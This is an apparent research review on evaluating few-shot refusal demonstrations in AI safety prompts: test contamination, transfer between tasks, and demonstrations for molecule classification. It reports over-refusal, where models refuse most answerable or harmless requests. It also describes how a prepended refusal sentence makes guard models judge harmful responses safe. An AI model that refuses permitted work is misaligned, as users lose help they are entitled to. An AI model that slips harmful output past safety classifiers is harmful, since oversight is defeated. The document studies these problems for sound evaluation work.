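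Duplicates within the test set also make it effectively smaller than it looks. Li and Long calculate an effective sample size as 1 / Σπ², where π is each group of related items' share of the test. Suppose 100 requests consist of 50 unique ones and ten groups of five near-copies. The effective size is then 1 / (50 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.05²), or about 33. At a safe rate of 90%, the standard error could be as high as 5.2 points instead of 3, which would make it more likely that a set of demonstrations wins by luck.

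Checking for overlap is easy. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) reports how similar each of its 110 test questions is to the closest of 174 training questions and the closest of 2,564 subtitle passages. No pair reached 0.8 on any of four measures. But word-based measures can miss a paraphrase, so a safety researcher should also compare embeddings and read the closest pairs. *Chain of Risk* (2026) goes further by removing near-duplicates before splitting its requests into sets, and by holding out four whole benchmarks, including AdvBench, for a separate test. Neither check can detect overlap with the model's own training data, such as molecules it has memorized.

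### Lucky draws and repeated looks

A researcher who draws three demonstrations at random, scores them once and publishes the result hasn't biased it, but readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the method and how much from the draw. The bias begins when the researcher is free to draw again. Suppose every set has a true safe rate of 90%. Each set will score 94% or more on 100 new requests about 12% of the time, so a researcher who redraws until one does will need eight or nine tries on average, and the paper may describe only the last.

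The choice of demonstrations can also skew comparisons between systems. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) takes demonstrations only from training data and uses the same ones for each system it compares, so a difference in scores cannot come from one system getting a luckier set. A shared set could still suit one system better, so the comparison should be repeated with several sets.

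Revising the examples after reading the test failures raises the score more directly. If a prompt fails on 10 of 100 test requests, and five of those concern fake documents, its author might add an example refusal about fake documents. If that fixes all five, the score rises to 95%, but the prompt may be no better on any other subject. The change could help users, but its benefit can no longer be measured on those 100 requests because they are now part of the selection set.

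This contamination can pass from one paper to the next. Perez and colleagues advise against reusing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark, and the advice also applies to demonstrations. A set of example refusals that became popular because it did well on AdvBench needs to be tested on a different benchmark.

Choosing which results to count can distort a score even more than choosing examples. Li and Long point out that no general correction can fix a score if the researcher can select the test items afterward. A prompt that produces safe responses only 20% of the time will succeed on about 200 of 1,000 requests, and a report on 100 of those 200 would show perfect safety. Hardly anyone would do this on purpose, but dropping requests that seem "ambiguous" after seeing the responses is a mild version of it. So is leaving some models out of an average. In experiments by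 Wang and colleagues, whether demonstrations appeared to help a role prompt depended on whether some models were left out.

### Over-refusal left out

Researchers who choose demonstrations by safe rate alone will tend to pick the ones that make the model refuse everything. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.836, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This result compares different models, but different sets of demonstrations could easily show the same pattern within one model.

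Testing on held-out harmful requests does not prevent researchers from choosing demonstrations that cause over-refusal. The chosen demonstrations do make the model refuse more, so both the high safe rate and the unmeasured over-refusal will recur on new requests.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from a different kind of refusal, in which a model should decline to answer because the documents it was given are contradictory or incomplete. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

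Over-refusal has to be measured on harmless requests alone. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) computes over-refusal from only the 250 safe prompts. Including the unsafe prompts would count correct refusals as mistakes. In their audit of In-Context Defense, Zhang and colleagues swap the two counts in the text, although their percentages match the correct counts.

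### When the judge rewards a phrase

So far the calculations have assumed that the judge is right. Demonstrations make that assumption riskier, because a model may copy the wording of a refusal and then supply the harmful material anyway. Phrase matching misses such cases, as *SoK* (2025) also warns, and many language-model judges do too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) collected answers to 576 safety-related prompts, made a copy of each with an apology added at the start, and asked eleven models which version was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic version by 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while Command R favored the original by 49. These models are now old, and the test was artificial. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one side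 shifted the results by 12 to 15 points for the three GPT-4 models.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues found the same problem in guard models, which are classifiers trained to detect harmful requests and responses. They tested nine guards from six families on 282 responses that people had labeled harmful, inserting a sentence of refusal into each and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal, such as "The capital of France is Paris."

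The table gives the results for sentences placed at the start of the response, for the five guards whose training data is known.

| Guard model | Training data | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
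| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The training data is a likely explanation. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can score well by learning that a refusal phrase means a safe response. Aegis2 adds 5,200 varied safe responses, including explanations of harm and offers of other help. Refusals fooled the two guards trained on these responses hardly more than the control sentences did.

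Five guards are too few to prove this, since they also differ in other ways. But the effect appeared outside this group in Llama Guard 3, whose training data is not public. Its 1B version changed its verdict for 18.1% of the responses, and its 8B version for 6.4%. Feng and colleagues showed that the weakness can be partly separated from the guards' useful abilities. They switched off a small share of the components inside seven guards, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

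Suppose that 20 of 100 responses in a few-shot experiment are harmful, both with and without demonstrations. WildGuard-7B detected about 67% of the unaltered harmful responses, so it would catch 13 or 14 of the 20, and the safe rate would appear to be about 86%. If the demonstrations made every harmful response open with the most effective of the three refusals, the guard would catch only about six, and the safe rate would appear to be 94%. The safe rate would seem to improve by nearly eight points, even though it is actually 80% in both cases.

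That is close to the worst case, because few models would add a refusal sentence to every harmful response. Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves, so the size of the effect in real few-shot output is unknown. A researcher can estimate it by deleting refusal sentences from a sample of responses and judging them again. If many verdicts change from safe to unsafe, the sentences were influencing the judge. Having people read some responses without knowing which prompt produced them also helps.

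The text given to the judge also affects the results. For one type of jailbreak, *SoK* found that the harmfulness rate from HarmBench's judge differed by 71 to 87 points on the same saved responses, depending on whether the judge received the original harmful request or the disguised version. A report should therefore state exactly what text the judge received.

### A reporting procedure

Most of these problems disappear if researchers divide their data before they write any examples and then report more than one number. A sound procedure for a few-shot safety prompt looks like this:

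1. Group near-duplicate requests, then divide the groups into a pool for demonstrations, a selection set and a test set, so that near-copies never end up on different sides. Take a second test set from a different source if possible.
2. Write down the instruction, the selection rule and the judge before looking at any test results.
3. Compare candidates on the selection set only. Record how many sets were tried, including those written by hand and abandoned.
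4. Run the chosen set on the test set, ideally once, and report how many times anyone used the test set. Perez and colleagues recommend the same for all few-shot research.
5. Draw at least ten random sets from the pool, with the same number and mix of demonstrations as the chosen set. Report their mean, their standard deviation and the worst result.
6. Run three controls on the same requests: no instruction and no demonstrations, the instruction alone, and the instruction with benign demonstrations of equal length.
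7. Give the safe rate and over-refusal for every prompt, with the number of requests behind each figure.

The controls separate explanations that a single score would mix together. Comparing the first with the second shows the instruction's effect. The benign demonstrations show whether extra conversational text is enough to change the model's behavior, whatever it says. The invented figures below show how the results might look.

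| Prompt | Safe rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no demonstrations | 78% | 3% |
| Instruction alone | 88% | 5% |
| Instruction and benign demonstrations | 87% | 4% |
| Instruction and random refusals, mean of ten sets | 90% | 9% |
| Instruction and random refusals, worst of ten sets | 84% | 16% |
| Instruction and chosen refusals, on the selection set | 96% | 6% |
| Instruction and chosen refusals, on the test set | 91% | 8% |

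The chosen refusals add three points to what the instruction achieves alone, but they also increase over-refusal by three points. Comparing 96% with 78% would wrongly credit the demonstrations with 18 points, because most of that gain comes from the instruction and another five points come from choosing and scoring the demonstrations on the same requests. The worst random set is less safe than using no demonstrations, so people who write their own could make their prompt less safe.

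Three points may also be too small to detect. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in a measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, but they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

When requests are scarce, a researcher can reuse them in a controlled way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. After the search for prompts ends, the researcher freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes requests that the search never used. A program randomly splits these requests into one part for weighting the prompts and one for scoring them, repeats this with new splits, and averages the results.

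A prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, and scores run from 0 to 1. With the standard setting, a prompt that scores 0.95 gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 0.90. The weighted average is therefore close to the plain average for the whole shortlist, so a developer who will deploy only the top-scoring prompt should use a setting that favors high scores more strongly, or an ordinary held-out test.

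A test set also becomes less useful as people keep using it. Muhamed and colleagues argue for generating new items each time. They had several language models rewrite answerable questions so that the correct response was to refuse, and kept a rewritten item only if every model approved it, because most of the models were too lenient with their own work. In one of their two benchmarks, models approved 91% of the items they had written and 82% of those written by other models. The same precaution would make sense for harmful and harmless requests, with a person checking a sample.

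### When hand-picking is legitimate

A developer who will deploy one fixed prompt can choose its demonstrations by hand, or try twenty sets and keep the best. Users will interact only with that prompt, so the average result over random sets doesn't matter to them. A fresh test of that prompt has to use the model, system instruction and message format that users will get.

A result from hand-picked demonstrations applies only to the prompt that contains them. It can support the claim "these three refusals raised our assistant's safe rate from 88% to 91%" without supporting the claim "refusal demonstrations make assistants safer." The broader claim requires tests with random draws of demonstrations, more than one model, and requests from more than one source.

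Hand-picking is also harmless when it happens before any scoring. An expert might write a set of three refusals that represent a product's main risks, and test the set once. The winner's curse cannot arise with only one candidate set, although the examples may still resemble the test requests or cause over-refusal. If the test goes badly and the expert rewrites the examples, the next test needs new requests.

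## Whether demonstrations transfer between tasks in ordinary language

Example refusals that work on plain questions may not work on other kinds of request. Users bring up new subjects, put a harmful request inside a story, or paste in a document to classify. Demonstrations transfer when examples from one task improve results on another. A developer needs to know whether the old demonstrations will transfer to each new kind of request or whether it calls for new ones.

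The answer depends on what changes. Suppose a prompt contains a refusal to help someone get into a neighbor's email.

| What changes | New request | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The harm topic | Write me a fake doctor's note. | A refusal |
| The form of the request | Write a scene in which a hacker explains how to get into a neighbor's email. | A refusal, or a scene without working instructions |
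| The task | Is the following message safe or unsafe? (The message explains how to get into someone's email.) | "Unsafe" |

For the fake note and the hacker scene, the model only has to carry over a tendency to decline harmful requests. To label the message, it needs a rule that maps inputs to labels, but the refusal demonstration shows neither the two labels nor how to choose between them. The tendency to decline could even make the model worse at this task, because a moderation tool that refuses to label harmful messages is useless.

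A disposition can apply to any request, so it should transfer more widely than a rule, as the hidden-concept account also predicts. Changing the topic does seem to matter fairly little. The only refusal in URIAL's prompt concerns torturing a friend, yet the prompt made small untuned models much safer on 200 hostile requests, few of which can have been about torture. There is less evidence on changes of form and task, and it is more mixed.

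### A ratio for measuring transfer

A simple way to measure transfer is to compare the gain from another task's demonstrations with the gain from the target task's own:

transfer ratio = (cross-task score − zero-shot score) / (in-task score − zero-shot score).

Suppose a model scores 60 with no demonstrations, 75 with demonstrations from another task and 90 with demonstrations from the target task. The gains are 15 and 30 points, so the ratio is 15/30, or 0.5, which means the other task's demonstrations gave half the benefit of the target task's. A ratio of 1 means both sets worked equally well, and 0 means the other task's demonstrations did not change the score.

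The ratio becomes unreliable when the in-task gain is small. If each of the scores above came from its own sample of 200 requests, the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.12, which is tolerable. Scores of 88, 89 and 90 also give a ratio of 0.5, but the standard error is about 1.4, which is too large for the ratio to be useful. The ratio will also be too low if a researcher chose the in-task demonstrations because they scored well on the test requests, since that inflates the in-task gain.

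A further problem with refusals is that a prompt can raise the score by making the model refuse everything. In this invented example, d′ again measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Demonstrations | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| From another task | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |
| From the target task | 90% | 6% | 2.84 |

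The borrowed demonstrations made the model more likely to refuse requests but worse at telling which ones it should refuse. The transfer ratio is 0.5 for refusals of harmful requests but −0.4 for d′, which measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A theorem on refusals and its limit

In their theorem on why one or two refusals should be enough, Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a harmful component and a safe one,

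P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S,

where λ is the harmful component's share. The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Both components are equally likely to produce any given request, so the requests themselves are no evidence about which component is at work.
- Earlier conversation does not change how either component answers a request.
- The safe component is at least e^Δ times as likely as the harmful one to produce each demonstrated refusal. The number Δ measures how far apart the components are.

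Each refusal then divides the odds of the harmful component by at least e^Δ. Wei and colleagues show that after k refusals, the expected harmfulness of the reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds that of the safe component by at most 2e^(−kΔ)/(1 − λ). To keep this excess below a tolerance ε, it is sufficient that

k ≥ [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)] / Δ.

With a separation Δ of 2, a harmful share λ of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the right-hand side is (0.69 + 0.11 + 3.00)/2, or about 1.9, so two examples are enough. Raising the harmful share to 0.9 only increases the number to three, whereas reducing the separation to 0.5 instead increases it to eight.

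Wei and colleagues' theorem assumes that the demonstrations and the test request come from the same distribution of harmful requests, so it doesn't establish transfer to a new task. They write that the demonstrations may have nothing to do with the user's task, but their measured results don't cover that case either, because the demonstrations and test requests both came from AdvBench.

The proof uses the shared distribution only to bound the odds for the demonstrations, but extending it to a new task would require its assumptions to hold for that task as well. Even if the bound holds, it only guarantees that the model becomes nearly as safe as its safe component, so it gives no protection if that component fails to recognize harm in a new form. The second assumption also requires that the examples have no influence on how a component answers, such as by leading it to copy their format or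 labels. Experiments with examples from other tasks show that this influence can be very large.

### Borrowed examples in tests of accuracy

Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) ran the main early experiment, in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*. They took examples from ten source tasks, such as sorting news or answering yes/no questions, and tested them on five target tasks. Four of the targets were sets of multiple-choice questions, and the fifth was judging the sentiment of financial news. They used 500 questions per target, and for each question they put one example from the source task in the prompt, chosen for its similar wording. They also included a sentence describing each task, to mark where one ended and the next began.

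The table gives average accuracy over the five targets. The transfer ratios come from applying the formula to these averages.

| Model | No example | Example from another task | Example from the target task | Relative gain from another task | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 18.4% | 38.1% | 45.2% | 107% | 0.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 47.5% | 56.4% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 3.2% | 0.4 |

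The gain of 107% is relative to a very low starting point. LLaMA-2 7B scored only 4.2% on medical exam questions with four options, where guessing would get about 25%, so it evidently wasn't naming an option. One example of tagging the names in a sentence, a task unrelated to medicine, raised its score to 24.0%, about the level of guessing. Much of the apparent transfer in the smallest model was therefore learning to give a short answer of the right kind.

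GPT-3.5 already did that and gained the least. All of its average gain came from financial sentiment, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to an average of 73.4%. On the other four targets, the borrowed examples lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

Individual pairings show how badly the transfer ratio can behave. All of these are for LLaMA-2 7B.

| Source task → target task | No example | Cross-task | In-task | Transfer ratio |
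|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension → science exam | 8.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 0.95 |
| Tagging names → medical exam | 4.2% | 24.0% | 32.4% | 0.70 |
| Film reviews → financial sentiment | 34.1% | 65.0% | 33.3% | −38.6 |
| Tagging parts of speech → financial sentiment | 34.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 40.9 |

For financial sentiment, the in-task example lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which is well within chance. The film reviews nearly doubled accuracy, but dividing their effect by that small drop gives a very large negative ratio. The part-of-speech example reduced accuracy almost to zero, yet its ratio is very large and positive. The three scores should therefore always accompany the ratio.

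The part-of-speech failure is the most relevant to safety prompts. When asked whether a piece of financial news was positive, negative or neutral, the model produced a string of grammatical tags like those in the example, even though the prompt described the new task. LLaMA-2 13B did almost as badly with the same example, falling from 65.4% to 2.2%, while GPT-3.5 fell only from 57.5% to 50.3%.

With more examples from the source task, accuracy mostly stayed flat, and it declined on some targets. Choosing the example at random was much worse than choosing a similar one. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the two methods on five source tasks. LLaMA-2 7B averaged about 39% with similar examples and 16% with random ones, and the latter is below its score with no example. With random commonsense questions as examples, it got nothing right on four of the five targets.

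Their comparison may also slightly favor borrowed examples. They picked each one from a pool of 10,000 for its similarity to the question, but seem to have drawn the in-task example without matching it to the question.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the task descriptions. The source task closest to the target was also the best source in 80% of cases. They tested only five targets, so this is a rule of thumb for choosing a source task.

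The researchers also used borrowed examples to create in-task ones. They had LLaMA-2 7B answer eight unlabeled target questions using examples from every source task, took a majority vote on each, and then used the questions with their voted answers as in-task examples. Average accuracy was 48.5%, about the same as with human labels (47.6%). Labels that the model produced without any examples gave only 26.9%. A safety developer could similarly have a model draft refusals for a new kind of request under the old prompt, then check them by hand before using them as demonstrations.

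### Model size and the choice of example

Two studies from April 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, repeat the test with newer models and with examples that show step-by-step reasoning. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 pairings of math and logic tasks on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy from zero-shot, in percentage points, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 when a program retrieved the examples by embedding similarity.

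| Source task → target task | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive proofs → logic puzzles | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| Artificial deductions → logic puzzles | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| School math → deductive proofs | −6.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| School math → artificial deductions | −6.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Liu and colleagues describe an "absorption threshold" in model size. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave unstable results, and adding examples often made them worse. Models with 12 to 32 billion parameters mostly improved, and improved more with more examples. The evidence supports a trend more clearly than a threshold, since even the 27B model got slightly worse in five pairings and school math was a poor source of examples for it.

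The retrieval method mattered most in the smallest model. Logic puzzles used as examples lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on artificial deductions by 27.6 points when a program matched them by shared words, and by 2.4 points when it matched them by embeddings. The 27B model gained 0.8 points with either method.

This trend seems to contradict the earlier experiment, where the weakest model gained most, but the models likely gained different things from the examples. LLaMA-2 7B needed the format of an answer, which almost any example could show. The newer models could already produce that format, so they could instead gain a pattern of reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma 3 27B skipped a step in a logic puzzle and restored it when given an example with a similar structure. A small model may be unable to extract the structure and be distracted by the rest of the example.

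Finding examples with the right structure is the aim of Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*. Their method looks inside the model instead of comparing texts:

1. Run questions from the source and target tasks through the model and record the average activity of each neuron (one of the many numbers the model computes along the way).
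2. Keep the neurons that are unusually active in both tasks, or unusually inactive in both.
3. Describe every question by the activity of those neurons alone.
4. For each new question, retrieve the two source examples with the most similar descriptions, using maximal marginal relevance to avoid near-duplicates.

The printed formula for the second step cannot select any neurons. It requires a neuron's average on each task to be higher than its average over both tasks together, which always lies between the two. The researchers' program presumably does something slightly different from the formula.

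In nine models, accuracy averaged over four pairings rose only 0.4 to 2.0 points over zero-shot. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest single gain, from 56.3% to 63.3% on logic questions with school-math examples, but its scores on the other three pairings fell slightly. In a separate comparison on the same logic questions, it scored 62.7% with the selected neurons and 60.3% with randomly chosen ones, so most of its improvement did not depend on selecting particular neurons. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model doesn't have.

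### Refusing harm and recognizing it

*SG-Bench* provides evidence from safety research that skill at one task need not carry over to another. It presents the same 1,442 harmful requests in several ways. In one test the model responds to the request. In another it chooses the better of two answers, one harmful and one a refusal, with an instruction to put harmlessness first. In a third it judges whether a given answer is safe. The table gives failure rates, including results with three demonstrations for the choosing and judging tasks. The last row averages all 13 models in the benchmark.

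| Model | Responding | Choosing, no examples | Choosing, three examples | Judging, no examples | Judging, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 6.5% | 24.7% | 15.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 20.5% | 16.3% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.1% | 66.1% | 23.4% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 56.2% | 50.8% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Average of 13 models | 0.8% | 26.5% | 21.5% | 28.6% | 16.9% |

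Safety training had taught these models, all from 2024 or earlier, to almost never comply with a plain harmful request, but many still could not reliably tell which answer was harmful. Llama-3-8B did worse than chance.

Llama-2-13B failed on 31.6% of the choices, and in nearly half of those failures it declined to answer. Adding refusal demonstrations to a moderation prompt could plausibly make such refusals more common.

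In *SG-Bench*, demonstrations improved judging in ten of the 13 models and choosing in eight. They also made some results worse, most strikingly for GPT-4 Turbo, whose failure rate at choosing almost quadrupled. These results don't test transfer, because the researchers wrote separate examples for each labeling task. *SG-Bench* therefore reports the in-task gain needed for the transfer ratio but not the cross-task score.

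The paper's jailbreak experiment is its closest approach to a transfer test. Adding three examples of ordinary instructions to a role prompt appeared to make every open model easier to attack than the role prompt alone did. That result may be due to a mislabeled column. The column is labeled as the role prompt followed by the examples, but for seven of the ten open models its figures are closer to those for the task prompt. Qwen1.5-14B, for example, failed 18.6% of the time with the role prompt, 36.4% with the task prompt and 36.1% with the examples. If the examples followed the task prompt instead, they lowered the open models' failure rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

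### From written descriptions to videos

*V-DEAL*, from July 2026, comes closer to testing refusals in a new form. It studies six open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that answer questions about videos. In the hardest cases, which pair a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question, the models gave harmful answers 48.3% of the time on average.

In a sample of 300 videos, the models' descriptions of the harmful intent matched the reference at least partly in 90% of cases. But measurements of the models' internal activity showed that a harmful video usually triggered a weaker tendency to refuse than a harmful question in text. The models usually identified the harm but failed to act on it, roughly the reverse of the problem with labeling.

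The remedy was a strict safety instruction, with or without eight refusal demonstrations. Each demonstration consists of a written summary of a video, such as one showing a fake diploma, followed by a harmful question and a refusal. The demonstrations therefore differ from the test in containing no video and in how openly the question reveals its purpose.

The average attack success rate fell to 0.80% with the instruction alone and to 0.09% with the demonstrations added. The written demonstrations may have carried over to real videos, but the instruction had already prevented nearly all the harmful answers, leaving few for the demonstrations to prevent. The further drop came from Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, whose combined harmful answers fell from 113 to 5 out of 5,020. Three other models gave no harmful answers with the instruction alone, and Qwen2.5-VL's count rose from seven to eight.

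Even this modest gain is doubtful for two reasons. First, the demonstrations describe items from one of the benchmarks used in the test, so some of the benefit may come from overlap. Second, when the researchers tested Qwen2-VL on the whole of a different benchmark, the attack success rate was slightly higher with the demonstrations (0.24%) than with the instruction alone (0.14%).

*V-DEAL* also reports no test of the remedy on harmless videos, so it is unknown how often the remedy causes unnecessary refusals. With demonstrations, five of the six models refused at least 98% of requests. Since the instruction tells the model to refuse whenever it is unsure, some of these models may have been refusing nearly everything.

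### Caution from ordinary tasks

A disposition can sometimes carry over from one task to another even when the prompt contains no refusals. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email account or a file system. They gave seven open models 400 harmful tasks, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Every model's safe rate was 9 to 52 points higher after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 5.7% to 38.8% after one ordinary task and to 57.8% after 20.

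To find out what caused this, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation. With Llama-3.3-70B, 20 genuine tasks raised the safe rate from 24% to 62%. The rate rose to 86% when they replaced the agent's replies with agreeable phrases such as "Sure, I can help", but was only 26% when they replaced the user's requests with random text. They suggest that a run of normal tasks activates a more careful "agent persona". But in Qwen3.5-9B, random requests worked slightly better than genuine ones, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

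This is good evidence that safety can improve without any demonstration of refusal, but the change of task was limited because the ordinary tasks used the same tools and came from the same scenarios as the harmful ones. Harmless examples are less dependable in ordinary conversation. They reduced compliance with harmful requests in only two of the four models that Dai and Patel tested, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues their effect depended on the instruction that preceded them.

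### How far accuracy results bear on refusal

The experiments on math, logic and exam questions are a poor guide to how much a refusal prompt will help on a new task, because copying from the demonstrations lowers accuracy but raises the refusal score on harmful requests. A model that copies grammatical tags into a sentiment task gets the answer wrong, but a copied refusal is the right response to a harmful request even if the model didn't understand the request. Accuracy experiments may therefore underestimate how easily refusals spread to new tasks. The same copying would also make the model refuse harmless requests.

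The size of the gains may not carry over either. LLaMA-2 7B improved so much because it had not been trained as an assistant, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. Most deployed models have already been trained to refuse, so they are closer to GPT-3.5 and have little to gain on familiar requests. The video models show that a larger gap can appear when the input changes, but a written instruction closed most of that gap.

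The advice to choose similar examples needs particular care in safety prompts. It makes sense when the model has to work out an answer, but In-Context Defense worked against some jailbreaks with randomly chosen refusals. Choosing by similarity will also often match a harmless request that sounds dangerous with an example of a refusal. There is little reason to expect the same model-size threshold either, because following a proof from another subject is probably harder for a model than continuing to refuse.

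The warning about copied labels applies directly to a developer who moves a prompt full of refusals from a chatbot to a sorting tool. The tool will probably return some refusals where labels belong, especially if it uses a small model.

None of these experiments compares refusals from one task with refusals from another on the same harmful requests, although the test would be simple to run. A researcher could take requests to summarize documents, some of them harmful, and try four prompts: an instruction alone, and the same instruction with refusals of ordinary questions, with refusals to summarize, or with harmless summaries. The instruction alone would be the baseline in the transfer ratio. The researcher would then calculate the ratio for both the safe rate and d′ to see whether the refusals of ordinary questions had made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones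 or only more likely to refuse.

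## Choosing demonstrations for classifying molecules and biological sequences

Developers can also use few-shot prompts to predict whether a molecule reaches the brain or whether a stretch of DNA switches on a gene. They then have to choose examples from a pool of labeled molecules or sequences. The usual advice to pick examples that resemble the new item is harder to follow here, because two similar-looking strings can represent very different things.

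### Molecules and sequences as text

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and a repeated digit marks two atoms that join to close a ring. The notation usually leaves out hydrogen because bonding rules determine where it goes. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written as CCO, and caffeine as CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C.

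Biological sequences are simpler to write down. DNA is written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each of its four building blocks, and RNA has U in place of T. Proteins use 20 letters, one for each standard amino acid. One of the two chains of human insulin begins GIVEQCC, which stands for glycine, isoleucine, valine and so on.

Comparing such strings letter by letter can be badly misleading.

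| Strings | Letters that differ | What the strings stand for |
|---|---|---|
| CCO and OCC | 2 of 3 | The same molecule, ethanol |
| CCO and COC | 2 of 3 | Ethanol, a liquid, and dimethyl ether, a gas |
| GGTATTGTT and GGCATCGTG | 3 of 9 | DNA for the same three amino acids |

By this count, dimethyl ether is as close to ethanol as ethanol is to itself. Language models have the further difficulty that they break long SMILES strings into tokens that need not match chemical units, as Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* When they asked GPT-4 for the formulas of 100 molecules, it was right at most 8.6% of the time, even with 20 similar examples in the prompt. In one case it counted nine carbon atoms in a molecule that has eight.

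### Fingerprints and alignments

Chemists usually compare molecules by structure instead. A program computes a fingerprint, which records the small patterns of atoms and bonds that a molecule contains. If one molecule has A features, another has B, and they share C, their Tanimoto similarity is

C / (A + B − C).

The denominator counts every feature found in either molecule once. If two molecules have 40 and 50 features and share 30, they score 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 30/60 = 0.5. CCO and OCC score 1 because they describe the same molecule and produce the same fingerprint. But the measure weights all features equally, even though a single group of atoms may determine whether a molecule binds to an enzyme.

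The counterpart for sequences is alignment-based identity. A program lines up two sequences, inserts gaps where letters seem to be missing, and calculates the share of positions that match. Without gaps, ACGTTGCA and ACGTGCA match only in the first four positions when compared from the left. Adding one gap to the shorter sequence gives ACGT-GCA, which matches the longer one in seven of eight positions.

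Proteins with nearly identical sequences can have different functions. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) took 20 kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and replaced one amino acid that the reaction depends on. In a protein of 300 amino acids, the altered version would be 99.7% identical to the original. A nearest-neighbor search would therefore retrieve the original as a demonstration labeled "active", which is probably the wrong label for the altered protein.

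Current models can sometimes detect the difference without examples. Claude Fable 5.2 classified all 20 original kinases as active and none of the versions in which Mungall and Joachimiak had replaced a key aspartate. In a wider test on 38 enzymes, it classified only 3 of 58 versions as active when the change was at a catalytic site, but all 58 when a matching change was at a position with no known function. Nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answers are predictions.

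Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* that proteins less than 70% similar may still have the same function.

### An early test on molecules

Guo and colleagues ran the main early comparison of random and structurally similar demonstrations. Their benchmark covers eight chemistry tasks, one of which is answering yes or no about a molecule's property. They tested this task on 100 molecules from each of five datasets and retrieved similar examples by Tanimoto similarity. The table gives F1 scores. Random forest and XGBoost are conventional programs that learn from a whole set of labeled molecules instead of a few examples.

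| Method | Enters the brain | Binds to an enzyme | Inhibits HIV | Toxic in lab tests | Failed trials as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, 4 similar | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4, 8 similar | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, 8 random | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
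| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

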